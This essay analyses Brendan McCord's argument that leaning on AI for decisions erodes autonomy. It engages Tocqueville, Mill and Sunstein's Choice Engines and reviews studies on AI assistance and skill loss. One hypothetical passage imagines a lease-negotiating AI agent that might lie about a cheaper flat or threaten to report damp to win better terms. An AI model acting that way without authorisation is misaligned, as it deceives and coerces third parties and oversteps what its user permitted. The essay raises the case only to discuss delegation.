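# Brendan McCord on AI, Delegation and Human Self-Direction

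## What does McCord fear, and what does he take from Tocqueville?

Brendan McCord is an American technology entrepreneur who founded and chairs the Cosmos Institute, a non-profit that works on artificial intelligence (AI) and human flourishing. After a degree at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he became a submarine officer and spent 610 days underwater, mostly under ice. According to the Mercatus Center's biography, *Brendan McCord*, he was founding chief executive of two AI start-ups that sold for $400 million, the principal founder of the first applied AI organisation in the US Department of Defense, and the author of the department's first AI strategy. He came to philosophy late, when he had sold his companies, had a second child and wanted to know what living well meant (McCord and Green, *From Philosophy to Code*, 2025). Cosmos launched in 2024 by funding the Human-Centered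 AI Lab at Oxford, which brings philosophers and technologists together to turn philosophical ideas into software, according to Daily Nous' *New “Human-Centered AI Lab” at Oxford* (2024). The lab's director, the philosopher Philipp Koralus, holds a chair named after McCord.

McCord fears that people will voluntarily stop working out for themselves what to do, and eventually what to want, because an AI system does it well for them. Bi (2025), in *Transcript for Interview with Brendan McCord on Autonomy and AI*, describes a friend who spends hours a day asking ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, where to eat and what to write to women on dating apps. The friend is one of the smartest people Bi knows, and ChatGPT finds him better restaurants than he finds for himself. (Bi runs Cosmos with McCord, so he is a sympathetic source.) McCord told Caroline Green of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI that he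 expects such requests to escalate from breakfast to awkward social situations, then to the meaning of one's own emotions, and finally to simply asking what to do. He calls this end point "autocomplete for life".

McCord's fear rests on his beliefs that people who hand over their judgment gradually lose it and that judging for oneself matters even when a machine judges better. Experiments can test the first belief but not the second, which is about value.

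### Soft despotism and the tyranny of the majority

McCord draws on Alexis de Tocqueville to describe where this leads. Tocqueville was a French magistrate and political writer who toured the United States in 1831 and 1832 and published *Democracy in America* in two volumes, in 1835 and 1840. Though Tocqueville wrote mainly about equality, McCord ranks him with C. S. Lewis and Martin Heidegger as one of the three greatest critics of technology in the Big Think video *Will AI erode human autonomy, or help us preserve it?*

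Tocqueville used "equality" to mean the end of inherited rank. Aristocratic society had bound each person to those above and below. Once the ranks went, people came to think that they owed nobody anything and withdrew into a small circle of family and friends, which Tocqueville called individualism. In *Working at the Same Time to Animate and to Restrain*, Ballingall (2019) describes how people who live apart lose the habit of joining with others, so they can no longer carry out their own plans or even meet their basic needs. They turn to the state to manage their affairs, but its help leaves them weaker and more isolated, so they need it again.

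At the end of the second volume, Tocqueville described the government that such people would eventually have. Readers usually call it soft despotism, but he called it a tutelary power, the power of a guardian over a ward. In a passage that McCord quotes at length in the Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, Tocqueville describes this power as "absolute, detailed, regular, far-seeing, and mild". It looks after people's pleasures and watches over their fate as a parent would, but a parent prepares children for adulthood, while the tutelary power keeps adults in childhood permanently, and they continue to elect it. In the Cosmos Institute's *Greatness and the Machine*, an essay from the summer of 2026, McCord explains why they would accept this. The guardian stands above everyone equally, so submitting to it takes away people's freedom but not their equality, which Tocqueville thought democratic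 people loved more.

Such people also lose patience with delay. Tocqueville used the word "forms" for procedures that slow a decision, such as a jury's deliberation or a legislature's debate, and he noticed that democratic citizens find them irritating. McCord reads a form as a pause between wanting something and having it. He thinks people exercise their will in that pause, because someone who gets everything at once never asks whether it was worth wanting. Tocqueville's emphasis was more political. He valued forms chiefly as a barrier between rulers and ruled, which slows down the strong and gives the weak time to look about them. McCord extends this restraint on governments to a restraint on oneself, which is fair, since Tocqueville traced the impatience with forms to a taste for quick and easy pleasures. Still, a jury protects a defendant from other people, and no one needs that protection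 when a man lets ChatGPT choose his dinner.

McCord's essay connects soft despotism to another of Tocqueville's fears, the tyranny of the majority. Tocqueville thought majority opinion in a democracy weighs on people so heavily that they censor themselves, until no one listens to dissent and independent thought fades. McCord argues that in Tocqueville's day public opinion influenced what people thought while the state managed what they did, and the gap between the two left people some room for independence. In his view, an AI assistant closes that gap because it both frames the question and carries out the task, in private, through a single interface for each person.

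This is a better point about AI than about Tocqueville, who had already wondered why a tutelary power should not relieve people of the trouble of thinking altogether. AI supplies the means, because a chatbot can draft a citizen's letters and suggest what he should conclude from the newspaper, which a nineteenth-century ministry could not do.

### Autonomy and agency

McCord worries about people who are doing well by most measures but lack what he calls autonomy. Writing for the Cosmos Institute on nudges (changes in how options are presented that steer a choice without removing any option), he distinguishes autonomy from agency. Agency is the capacity to get what one wants, and it is measured by outcomes and available options. Autonomy, from the Greek for self-rule, means setting for oneself the standards by which one judges the options. A person has it when she decides what to want by exercising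 her own judgment.

A woman who needs a car asks an AI adviser, of the kind the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls a Choice Engine, which one to buy. She accepts the answer and gets a better car than she would have found alone, so her agency has gone up. Whether her autonomy has gone down depends on who set the standard for the choice. If she had decided that safety mattered more to her than price, and the system searched on those terms, the standard was hers. But the system set the standard if it inferred her priorities from her data and she never weighed them herself. McCord has this second case in mind. He grants that one car is trivial, but he worries about a decade in which she makes every significant choice this way.

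In *Tool or Tyrant* (2024), McCord defined autonomy as freedom in one's mind and actions, including protection from outside coercion. By 2026 he was defining it as a "cultivated capacity to author your own reasoning", which means framing the question, weighing what matters and owning the judgment. The narrower definition suits the newer threat of AI assistants, which don't coerce anyone. But it leaves somewhat unclear whether autonomy is a capacity or the use of one. If it is a capacity, a person keeps it while delegating, and delegation does harm only if it weakens their judgment. If it is the use of that capacity, a person loses a little autonomy each time they accept a recommendation without examining it, even if their skill is unaffected.

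In *Tool or Tyrant*, a talk to a conference on Aristotle and the ethics of AI, McCord drew on Aristotle for an account of tools. People pursue some goods for their own sake and others, including tools, as means. Tools cannot give anyone a good life, yet nobody lives well without them, so people come to depend on useful tools and are vulnerable as a result. McCord repeats Plato's example of writing, which weakens memory, and adds the automatic toilet flush, which removes "the tiniest act of virtue". AI is a harder case because it talks and seems to think, so people easily forget that it is a means. The distinction between means and ends explains why he does not object to delegation as such. Being a bad navigator hardly bothers him, he told Green, but a person who loses the habit of deliberating about ends has lost something that both a flourishing life and a self-governing society depend on.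 He departs from Aristotle by rejecting the idea that law should enforce a ranking of purposes, and he credits markets with providing much of the equipment for a good life.

### From central control to the private interface

McCord's early statements located the danger elsewhere, in recommender systems and top-down proposals for governing AI. The Cosmos Institute's *The Machine Stops* takes its title from E. M. Forster's 1909 story, in which people live underground in separate cells and a Machine meets their every need. McCord argued that two forces were pushing the real world that way. The first was recommender systems, the software that picks the next video or post, which by the institute's estimate mediate about a fifth of waking life. The second was the wave of proposals for governing AI from the top down. He used "soft despotism" to mean "a strong, centralized system" that offers safety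 and convenience. He raised the same concerns in the conference talk, which he gave in Athens on 20 June 2024, as the Institute for Ethics in AI's *The Lyceum Project* indicates. There he blamed "disempowering, centralizing forces" and described people living passively under a tutelary state or on preferences that algorithms had seeded. In *AI*, a paper for the Alliance for Responsible Citizenship, he likewise attacks those who fear catastrophe from AI and want transnational bodies to control it.

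By the summer of 2026, McCord no longer described soft despotism as the work of a central power. He wrote for the Cosmos Institute that questions about who owns the models, who controls the computing power and how to regulate the companies are real, but that they are Montesquieu's questions. Montesquieu, the eighteenth-century theorist of the separation of powers, feared concentrated power and wanted to divide it. McCord now argued that soft despotism isn't concentrated anywhere, so there is nothing to divide. It arrives through one helpful interface at a time. In his view, the protection against it is mores, the habits of heart and mind that no law can restore once a people has lost them.

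This is a change of emphasis, since the Athens talk already mentioned the seeded preferences, but it affects what one does next. Someone who fears central control will resist regulators and monopolies, whereas fearing the private interface means having to worry about what users ask for and about tools that please them.

McCord's earlier reading of *Democracy in America* is closer to the text than his newer one. Tocqueville's tutelary power is a central state, and the growth of central administration is the main theme of his closing chapters. McCord's newer essay even repeats Tocqueville's image of a timid flock with the state as its shepherd, which also suggests central control. McCord's own example raises a further problem for the newer reading. He imagines a journalist, Elena, whose rivals all consult the same AI system and reach the same consensus. The effect would be much weaker if they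 consulted ten systems that disagreed with one another. The ownership and number of models therefore directly affect the conformity that McCord, following Tocqueville, fears.

### How far the comparison holds

The state that Tocqueville imagined had officials, courts and no competitor, and people could leave it only by leaving the country. AI products compete, and a user who dislikes one can cancel it the same day. McCord ought to give this difference some weight. In answers to readers that the Cosmos Institute published in 2026, he defends decentralisation because it leaves people room to try things, get them wrong and leave.

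He replies that the freedom to leave means little to someone who can no longer judge whether to use it. After ten years of good advice, the car buyer can still opt out, but she lacks the developed faculties that would make opting out a real decision. This reply depends on evidence that delegation weakens judgment. A more modest defence relies less on that evidence. Switching suppliers does not end the habit, since a man who drops ChatGPT for Claude, its rival from the company Anthropic, still has a machine arranging his day. Leaving also gets harder with use, because the advice that Bi's friend enjoys is good only when the system knows a lot about him. Tocqueville's citizens also stayed mostly because they were comfortable.

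Even so, McCord's comparison fits the psychology of soft despotism much better than its politics. A government can tax and punish people who would rather manage alone, but a chatbot cannot, so people who keep the habit of judging for themselves can go on doing so while their neighbours give it up.

Tocqueville's remedy for individualism was political. In Ballingall's account, the Americans Tocqueville described resisted it by forming associations small enough for each member to help run. Success made them feel more capable and therefore readier to associate again. On this account, people practise freedom together, whereas a person could satisfy McCord's definition of autonomy alone. McCord is aware of this gap. In his answers to readers, he asks how free people will learn to govern themselves together when the infrastructure of daily life anticipates their choices and no longer makes them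 decide things with their neighbours. He concedes that the institutions for that do not exist yet.

Ballingall raises a more awkward problem. Tocqueville, though known as a champion of independence, thought that people must take many of their beliefs ready-made. He thought that a mind that tries to settle everything for itself soon tires, and then stops where it least should. Americans, he observed, followed Descartes's precepts without reading him. Each relied on his own reason, yet they still ended up as followers. On Ballingall's reading, democratic weakness starts with a kind of arrogance, a refusal to feel any need for guidance, and timidity comes later. If he is right, urging people to author their own reasoning could feed the weakness that McCord wants to cure. A reader of *In Defense of Self-Direction*, an essay on the Cosmos Institute blog about Tocqueville, Aristotle and Mill, made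 a more practical version of the point, arguing that modern life is so specialised that people can learn autonomy in a few niches at best and have to trust experts for everything else.

McCord can answer much of this. In his replies to readers, he says a person is autonomous when she reflects on a commitment and takes it on as her own, so she need not have invented it. He also allows that someone may freely choose to submit to religious authority. His essay on greatness ends by praising reverence for standards one did not set.

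Tocqueville wanted a stable tradition, religion above all, to supply a few foundations on which people could build some independence. A chatbot doesn't look much like that kind of authority either. It has an answer ready for nearly everything, including the small daily matters in which he wanted citizens to practice independence, and its makers replace it every few months. It has also learned from almost everything people have written, which puts it closer to majority opinion than to a creed.

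People still have to decide which questions to hand over. McCord's rule is that they may delegate the choice of means but must choose their ends themselves. The rule is sensible but hard to follow, because people often discover their ends while working out the means. The woman buying a car may not know how much she cares about space until she sees what it costs.

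## If AI chooses better than we do, why not let it?

Unlike many critics of AI, McCord would still object if the system knew far more than its user about cars, diets and pensions, nobody had rigged it to sell her anything, and people who followed its advice were glad they did. He argues against a formidable opponent, Cass Sunstein, whose arguments he says tend to become law. Sunstein wrote *Nudge* with the economist Richard Thaler in 2008 and then ran the White House's regulatory office from 2009 to 2012, according to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Ethics in AI Fifth Annual Lecture*.

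### Sunstein's case for Choice Engines

In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) argues that AI can be liberal. He treats the Victorian philosopher John Stuart Mill and the twentieth-century economist Friedrich Hayek as the defining defenders of free choice, and he emphasises their argument about knowledge, that people should choose for themselves because each knows her own circumstances better than any official could. In McCord's summary, Sunstein then says AI undermines this argument because it has more information than the chooser does about her biases, the gaps in what she knows and even what she will want next year.

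Sunstein's Choice Engine makes recommendations but leaves the decision to the user. Because she can refuse, he holds that it preserves her autonomy and dignity while correcting her mistakes. He has in mind engines that the law would authorise or even require.

In an earlier paper, *Brave New World*, Sunstein (2024) explains how these engines would work. He imagines a shopper who wants a laptop that costs under $1,200, weighs less than three pounds and runs for at least eight hours. The engine returns a few that fit. Sunstein values personalisation because blunt measures often reach the wrong people. Calorie labels, for instance, seem to affect people who have self-control more than people who lack it. An engine could help those who lack self-control and leave the others alone.

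Engines also vary in how paternalistic they are. If an employee picks a pension plan with high fees, a moderately paternalistic engine might make him confirm his choice and then click several more times. A highly paternalistic one would forbid the plan.

Sunstein warns that a Choice Engine might be crude, share human biases or serve the seller's interests. When he asked ChatGPT for a guide to manipulating people into buying an expensive car, it produced ten techniques. He wants legal safeguards against these risks. McCord thinks the greatest danger comes from a Choice Engine that works as intended, so his objection would remain even if the safeguards succeeded.

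### What choosing does for the chooser

In his Cosmos Institute essay on nudges, McCord replies that Mill had a second argument, which Sunstein noticed but did not pursue. McCord quotes Sunstein's remark that "the words of On Liberty are epistemic, but the music is romantic". In the romantic argument, people develop the ability to choose by making choices. Mill held that they exercise perception, judgment and even moral preference only when they make a choice, and that these powers, like muscles, improve only with use. Someone who does something because it is customary gets no practice in working out what is best or in wanting it.

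The comparison with muscles does not answer Sunstein by itself. A warehouse with a reliable forklift needs fewer strong workers. Similarly, if judgment is valuable only because it leads to good choices, a machine that chooses well makes it redundant. In *On Liberty*, Mill allowed that someone might be guided along a good path without using his own faculties, and asked what his worth as a human being would then be. McCord needs the stronger claim behind Mill's question, that being the kind of person who judges is worth something apart from the results.

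No experiment could establish that choosing for yourself has value even when someone else would choose better, but most people already believe some version of it. If parents could pick their grown daughter's job, friends and husband, and would pick better than she does, few people would say she loses nothing by letting them.

The stronger claim also protects freedom better than the argument from knowledge does. In *Brave New World*, Sunstein calls freedom of choice "only a presumption", which evidence can overturn when people do large and predictable harm to their future selves. This is consistent with the argument from knowledge. If people should be free because they know best, evidence that they don't weakens the case for their freedom.

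McCord's use of Hayek is less successful. Hayek defended markets because they draw on knowledge of particular times and places that no planner could collect. McCord argues that people create this knowledge by trying things, bearing the consequences and adjusting, so it doesn't exist beforehand for any human or machine to collect. For example, nobody knows whether people on a quiet street will buy noodles until a cook opens a noodle shop there.

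This is a good reason to doubt that AI will know best, but it is not a reply to someone who already accepts that it does. One part of the argument still applies in that case. Some of what a person wants doesn't exist until she has worked it out, so even a very accurate adviser can't look it up.

McCord also relies on a sentence in which Hayek condemns coercion because it "eliminates an individual as a thinking and valuing person". He says a helpful system could do the same without coercing anyone. But McCord, who complains that Sunstein uses Hayek selectively, relies on only part of this sentence. In the rest of it, Hayek says that coercion turns the person into a bare tool for someone else's ends, and an engine that finds a woman the car she wants doesn't do that.

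### Who decides what counts as a mistake

Figures in Sunstein's paper show how an engine could help McCord's car buyer. Sunstein cites a study by Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues, who found that buyers treat a dollar of future fuel costs as if it added only 16 to 39 cents to the purchase price. Suppose a hybrid costs $2,000 more than the petrol model and saves $4,000 in fuel over its life, in today's money. Even at 39 cents on the dollar, she values the saving at only $1,560, so she buys the petrol car. The engine counts the saving in full and ranks the hybrid first, and she is $2,000 better off if she accepts.

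McCord objects to this because she never weighed the trade-off herself, so she got no practice at doing so. He also objects that the engine, or whoever designed it, treated her attitude to the future as an error. According to McCord, Sunstein wants engines to steer people towards what they would choose if they were well informed and unbiased. Someone then has to decide which of their attitudes are biases.

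Sunstein's paper supports him on this second point. Sunstein concedes that neglecting one's future self is a mistake only if that future self is the same person, and he simply accepts that it is. He also reports research in which buyers paid close attention to fuel costs, so a woman who passes over the hybrid may just prefer the other car.

The engine could also count the harm her driving does to other people. Sunstein supposes, for simplicity, that a ton of carbon emissions does $100 of damage. A car that emits ten fewer tons over its life would then get a $1,000 advantage in the ranking, and a buyer who took the top recommendation could pay up to $1,000 extra for the sake of the climate. The money may be well spent, but spending it is a decision about what she owes to strangers, and if the engine counts carbon by default, she may never learn that she made it. McCord uses the term "constitutional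 drift" for the gradual version of this, in which a person's priorities come more and more from the system.

Sunstein offers a remedy that McCord does not discuss. An engine could ask buyers whether to count carbon, or show them the rankings with and without it, and could also show when each cost falls due. A buyer who uses such an engine sets the standard herself, and she may think harder about her priorities than she would in a showroom. McCord's complaint is strong against an engine that just tells her what is "Best For You", a design Sunstein also considers, but much weaker against one that shows its assumptions and lets her change them.

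### The case for deferring altogether

Some people would go beyond taking advice from AI to AI deference, which means adopting the system's judgment in place of one's own. McCord's fullest answer to them is the Cosmos Institute's *Live by the Claude, Die by the Claude*, which starts from a joke. In late 2024 someone posted on X about "Claude Boys", high-school students who carry AI everywhere, constantly ask it what to do and "live by the Claude and die by the Claude". Other people then acted out the joke by adopting the motto and building websites for it. McCord says there were hundreds of them but gives no source. Because they were playing a part, the episode doesn't show how many teenagers really let a chatbot run their lives.

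The serious case begins with the outside view, the practice of trusting base rates and the record of similar cases over one's own impressions. Insurers and forecasters do well by it. McCord imagines a proponent who extends it from prediction to morality, and he gives that proponent four arguments:

- People neglect scale. A single identifiable victim moves them more than a large number of statistical deaths, and they discount the future, so global poverty and the fate of later generations get too little attention.
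- They are morally confused, because their intuitions evolved for life in small tribes. McCord quotes the philosopher Will MacAskill, who thinks we should assume that we have "almost no idea what the best feasible futures look like".
- They coordinate badly. A system that could steer people, and limit their choices where necessary, might deal with climate change or a pandemic as Thomas Hobbes thought a sovereign would deal with disorder.
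- They fail to satisfy even their own preferences. They eat and drink too much, and fall in and out of love. If they report being happier with algorithmic guidance, a utilitarian can call their attachment to choosing one more bias.

McCord has at least half a dozen replies, but several of them fail if the AI really is reliable. He warns that a society in which everyone follows one decision rule becomes fragile because experiment dies out, but this matters only if the rule might be wrong. He points out that people who have almost no idea what a good future looks like can't be confident that maximising expected value is the right rule to give a machine. That is a fair objection to the proponent, but a system that was reliably right would have the right rule. He also asks how anyone could trust reports of satisfaction from people whose desires the system had shaped. In practice this may be his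 most important reply, since there is no guarantee that an AI is right, but the thought experiment assumes that guarantee.

McCord also objects that deference subordinates a person's own loyalties and projects to a global calculation. This is an objection to impartial utilitarianism rather than to deference itself, since a wise adviser need not be a utilitarian. It could tell a father to spend his savings on his own child.

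Other replies apply no matter how good the AI is. One is Mill's point that people don't develop if someone else solves every problem for them. McCord also argues that some goods, such as love of family and courage in war, can't be measured on a common scale. If so, a woman who must choose between nursing her father and taking a post abroad may have no best option for an AI to find. She has to decide which good to live by, and a more accurate AI would not help her do that.

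McCord adds that many choices matter because they express who a person is and whom he cares about. A man who visits a friend in hospital because his AI assistant told him to has done the right thing, but the friend would be sorry to learn why he came.

McCord contrasts deferring to AI with Adam Smith's account of moral judgment. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Smith proposed that people judge their own conduct by imagining how an impartial spectator would see it. Immanuel Kant and John Rawls also asked people to look beyond their own standpoint. McCord says that in all three accounts the person does the imagining, whereas someone who defers to an AI system receives a finished verdict from outside.

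The contrast is fair, although Smith also thought that people first learn to see themselves through the reactions of those around them. On his account, there would be nothing wrong with consulting a chatbot as one more onlooker, as long as the person then asked whether its view was just.

McCord's argument is weakest, and the argument from scale has real force, when bad choices harm other people. He defends the freedom to choose badly with the example of an adolescent who learns from poor decisions, most of which hurt mainly himself. A doctor who overrules a more accurate diagnosis to keep her judgment in practice puts her patient at risk, and her own development is a poor justification for that.

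The argument from coordination is weaker, because people can coordinate without giving up their judgment. When pollution is the only concern, Sunstein prefers a carbon tax to fuel-economy mandates. The tax makes drivers pay for the damage they do and lets them decide whether each trip is worth it.

### What an agent has to decide

Under McCord's rule, people may still delegate means but not ends. The line between the two is fairly clear when the task is choosing a route, but much less clear with AI agents, which act for a user by booking, buying or negotiating.

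A tenant might ask an AI agent to renew her lease on the best terms it can get. The landlord offers $150 a month off if she signs for two years instead of one. If the agent accepts, it has decided that her freedom to leave next summer is worth less than the $3,600 she saves. She may have been half thinking about a job in another city and told no one. The landlord might lower the rent further if the agent falsely claimed that she had found somewhere cheaper, or threatened to report the damp on the stairs. She has known him for nine years, but she didn't tell the agent how honest to be or how much his goodwill is worth. If she had negotiated herself, she would have settled both questions along the way, probably without noticing.

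The agent could bring such questions back to her, but if it brought back all of them, she might as well negotiate for herself. It therefore has to judge which ones she would care about, and that is a judgment about her ends too. Sunstein's engines have the same problem. He suggests that consumers could choose between versions called "Keep It Simple" and "Tell Me Everything". Alternatively, the system could assign them the one it predicts they would pick if they were informed and unbiased, but then it would be deciding how much they choose for themselves.

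McCord's rule is therefore easiest to apply to large ends that people can name in advance, such as whether to move to another city. When smaller ones come up along the way, the tenant can only check afterwards what the agent assumed, and she may already have signed the lease by then.

### Must everyone choose for themselves?

Some people, after thinking about it, prefer not to choose for themselves. In *Choosing Not to Choose*, Sunstein (2014) observes that many people want an institution they trust to handle their health or retirement plans, and may well pay for the service. Forcing them to choose overrides their wishes, and Sunstein calls this "choice-requiring paternalism". The New Rambler Review's *Affording Choice* gives satellite navigation as a case where people simply prefer to hand the decision over.

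McCord can reply that he isn't proposing to force anyone, since he rejects the idea that law should rank people's purposes for them. He can also say that a decision to delegate is autonomous when the person actually makes it, knows roughly what she is giving up and can take it back. A busy woman who leaves her pension in her employer's index fund meets those conditions. A shopper whom the system has put in "Keep It Simple" does not, because he never decided to delegate. Bi's friend is a harder case because he is happy with the arrangement but may have come to it gradually, through one restaurant choice after another, without ever deciding on it.

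The 2014 article also weakens McCord's charge that Sunstein measures only welfare and open options, and so cannot account for autonomy. After weighing the burden of deciding against the harm from mistakes, Sunstein added the value of learning and "of developing one's own preferences and values", which he thought might count in favour of active choosing. He also reported that most people rejected "predictive shopping", which relies on data about their past choices, and wanted to choose for themselves. But when he listed the dangers of Choice Engines ten years later, he named crude, biased and dishonest engines, and McCord is right that he should also have included what a good engine might do to its user's capacity to form preferences.

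One objection is that people rely on doctors, accountants and pilots, and nobody thinks this makes them less free. The best reply is that each of these experts covers one part of life. A surgeon can tell a violinist that an operation will probably add three years to his life but leave him unable to use one hand. She isn't an expert on whether he should have it, so he has to weigh her advice against what his wife and his orchestra want. A general-purpose assistant can give the medical advice and also do the weighing that specialists leave to him.

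This reply overstates how much people chose for themselves before AI. McCord writes that in all earlier human experience, the capacity to evaluate was an unavoidable by-product of having to choose. But Mill complained that most people around him followed custom and made no real choice. Without the engine, the car buyer might have bought whatever make her father drove. If she follows its ranking instead, she gets a better car, and it is hard to see what autonomy she has lost. McCord's argument applies fully only to choices that people would otherwise have thought through.

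A remaining objection is that McCord imposes one ideal of life on everybody. A monk who vows obedience lets his abbot decide where he lives and what work he does, yet his life is considered good in many traditions. McCord tolerates people who freely submit to religious authority. That answers the objection in the case of the monk, who reflected before he took the vow, but it is a weaker answer for someone born into an obedient community who never thought of leaving.

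McCord can fairly answer that Sunstein isn't neutral either. An engine that treats impatience as a bias relies on a view of how to live, and its users may not know that. But this only shows that both men hold an ideal, and McCord's is more demanding than it needs to be. In the essay on deference he claims that gains elsewhere cannot make up for a loss of autonomy. Taken literally, that would forbid giving up even the smallest amount of judgment to save a life, and it is hard to reconcile with his relaxed attitude to delegating navigation. He could say instead that judging for oneself is a great good that other goods sometimes outweigh. He would then have to say how much of that good a person loses by delegating, which depends partly on what happens to her judgment afterwards.

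## Does delegating to AI weaken judgment?

McCord claims that people gradually lose the ability to choose by letting AI choose for them. In the Cosmos Institute essay on nudges, he describes constitutional drift as a ratchet because each time a person defers, deferring again makes more sense.

### How the drift works

If a woman eats sensibly all day but raids the fridge at ten at night, her AI adviser might treat the late snack as a lapse rather than a pleasure and help her stop. She feels better, trusts it with more decisions, and slowly adopts its standard for what counts as a lapse. Its later advice draws on choices it has already influenced, until her wants and its recommendations match. McCord thinks that to the person this feels like becoming more rational.

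A person who delegates decisions to AI gets less practice at making them. As she falls further behind the system, it becomes more reasonable for her to defer to it, which leaves her even further behind. Checking how well each decision turned out won't reveal this problem.

McCord gives the example of Elena, a journalist. At first she has an AI assistant summarise long documents and sharpen her draft interview questions, as a good intern would. Then she begins to use it by default. It learns her beat and style, she files faster than ever, and her editor is delighted. She feels more than ever that she is thinking for herself, but the assistant now filters what she reads before she has formed a view.

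Elena's story is invented and leaves out people who might stop her. Editors want stories their rivals don't have, so an editor should eventually object if a reporter's angle always matches everyone else's. Someone choosing a career or a husband has no editor to object, so the private cases are more worrying than the professional one.

As a hypothetical example of how the ratchet would work, suppose that a user judges 75 of every 100 choices well, the system judges 85 well, and each year of deferring lowers her score by 3 points.

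| Years of deferring | Good choices per 100, deciding alone | Good choices per 100, deferring | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 | 85 | 10 |
| 5 | 60 | 85 | 25 |
| 10 | 45 | 85 | 40 |

Her results stay at 85 throughout. She had a reason to defer on the first day, so her declining skill doesn't start the process. It does increase the number of extra mistakes she would make if she stopped deferring, from 10 per hundred choices to 40. It also makes her more vulnerable if the system gets worse. Suppose a new owner adjusts it to favour advertisers and its score drops to 65. At the start she would have done better alone, but after five years she scores 60, so she is still better off using a system that partly works against her. McCord has this in mind when he warns that a manipulative system exploits the same habit of deferring that a good one encourages.

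The illustration assumes that the loss continues at a steady rate, but it may not. If she keeps some basic competence and her score never falls below 69, the gap stops growing after two years, at 16 points. If she hands over only her shopping and still argues about budgets at work, that practice may preserve her judgment. The ratchet also depends on how quickly she relearns. If she regains 3 points for every year of deciding for herself, she needs five years to undo five years of deferring, and at 100 choices a year she makes 95 more mistakes during her recovery than the system would have made. But if her judgment all comes back in a month, as driving does for many people, there is almost no ratchet. None of the studies McCord cites measures how fast people lose or regain judgment.

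The numbers also depend on a fixed standard for good choices, but McCord expects that standard to change. A user who has adopted the system's standard could report a score near 100, even if she would have disapproved of her choices ten years earlier.

### The studies McCord cites

McCord offers three studies from 2025 as early evidence. The most relevant, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), is a field experiment on mathematics teaching with nearly a thousand high-school students. According to The Hechinger Report, the students were in Turkey, and the researchers randomly assigned whole classes to practise with a ChatGPT-style chatbot, with a tutoring version of it, or without AI. Each class had four 90-minute sessions, followed by tests without AI. Students who used the ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than those who practised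 without AI, but 17% worse in the test.

McCord reports those two figures but leaves out the tutor, which gave hints and withheld answers. Students who used it did 127% better in practice and about as well as the control group on the test. So the harm depended heavily on the tool's design, though the large improvement in practice produced no extra learning. The ordinary chatbot gave the right answer only about half the time, and its method was wrong in 42% of cases, so some of the harm may have come from bad explanations. The students who used the chatbot didn't think they had learned less, which fits McCord's view that people don't notice the loss.

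The second study McCord cites is about speed. Joel Becker and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had 16 experienced open-source developers complete 246 of their own tasks, with AI allowed on a random selection. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. McCord writes that the developers believed they were 24% faster, but that was their forecast before the work. Afterwards they estimated 20%, the figure that Dubach (2026) gives, so the gap between their belief and the measured result was 39 percentage points, not 43.

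A bigger problem is that the slowdown may be out of date. METR (2026) later estimated that AI cut task times by 18% for developers who returned from the original study (with a range from a 38% cut to a 9% increase) and by 4% for new recruits (from a 15% cut to a 9% increase). Both estimates are compatible with no effect. But METR thinks that AI probably did speed developers up by late 2025, and that the true gain could be much larger than these estimates, because the developers and tasks that benefited most tended to drop out of the experiment.

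Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, attributes the dropouts to developers now relying on AI so much that they refuse to work without it. They may still be able to, just as a carpenter who won't give up his power saw may still know how to use a handsaw. Neither the original trial nor the follow-up tested whether developers had become worse programmers. The two studies do give some reason to distrust people's own accounts of what AI does for them. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap, reported the smallest gains in the value of their work.

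McCord reports that in the third study, Fernandes and colleagues found that people who knew more about AI were worse at judging how well they had performed with its help. He concludes that the people most immersed in AI were the most wrong about what it was doing to their independent capacity. This doesn't follow, because someone can misjudge how well she did with AI and still know what she can do without it, and knowing a lot about AI isn't the same as relying on it.

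### Stronger evidence from 2026

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with a total of 1,222 people. Participants worked through fractions or reading-comprehension questions, some of them with OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. They had given GPT-5 the correct solutions to the fraction problems, so bad explanations can't account for those results.

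In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57% of the final problems, against 74% in the control group. But the researchers had excluded people who couldn't do basic fractions, and some weak participants in the AI group may have passed that screening by copying answers. In a second experiment, they screened everyone before the AI appeared, and the scores were closer, at 71% against 77%. In the reading experiment, the scores were 76% against 89%. People who had used AI also skipped more questions, although this difference was not statistically significant in the second experiment.

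The kind of help people asked for seems to have mattered a great deal. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and those participants solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the control group. Participants chose how to use the AI, so the ones who asked for hints may simply have been more motivated.

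People who copied answers probably got less practice and then had less patience, since nobody forgets how to add fractions in fifteen minutes. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so working alone feels harder and handing over the next task becomes more attractive. This is close to McCord's ratchet, except that it works more through effort than ability. The suggestion is also untested, since the experiments ended after one short session and didn't measure whether the effect lasted until the next day.

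Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a larger effect on a harder task. They asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar Python library, half of them with an AI assistant, and then quizzed everyone without AI. According to Anthropic, where the research took place, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%. The AI group was not significantly faster at the task. The gap in scores was widest on finding errors in code, the skill a programmer needs to check an AI system's work.

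Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of how people worked. The four participants who handed all the coding to AI finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39%. The seven who asked only conceptual questions and fixed their own mistakes took 22 minutes and scored 65%. These groups are tiny, but the pattern matches the one in the fraction experiment. It also matches the logic-puzzle results in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026), where people who reasoned more on their own while AI was available gained more ability. People in that study also asked for help more often when it cost less.

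AI agents make delegating even easier. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to do more harm than chatbots because the user doesn't have to work out what to ask. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) supports this, finding that coding agents raise productivity but harm understanding. METR (2026) reports that many developers now run several agents at once, which presumably leaves them less time to follow what each one does. All of this concerns programmers, though, and an agent that writes code for an expert may affect her differently from how one that negotiates a lease affects a tenant.

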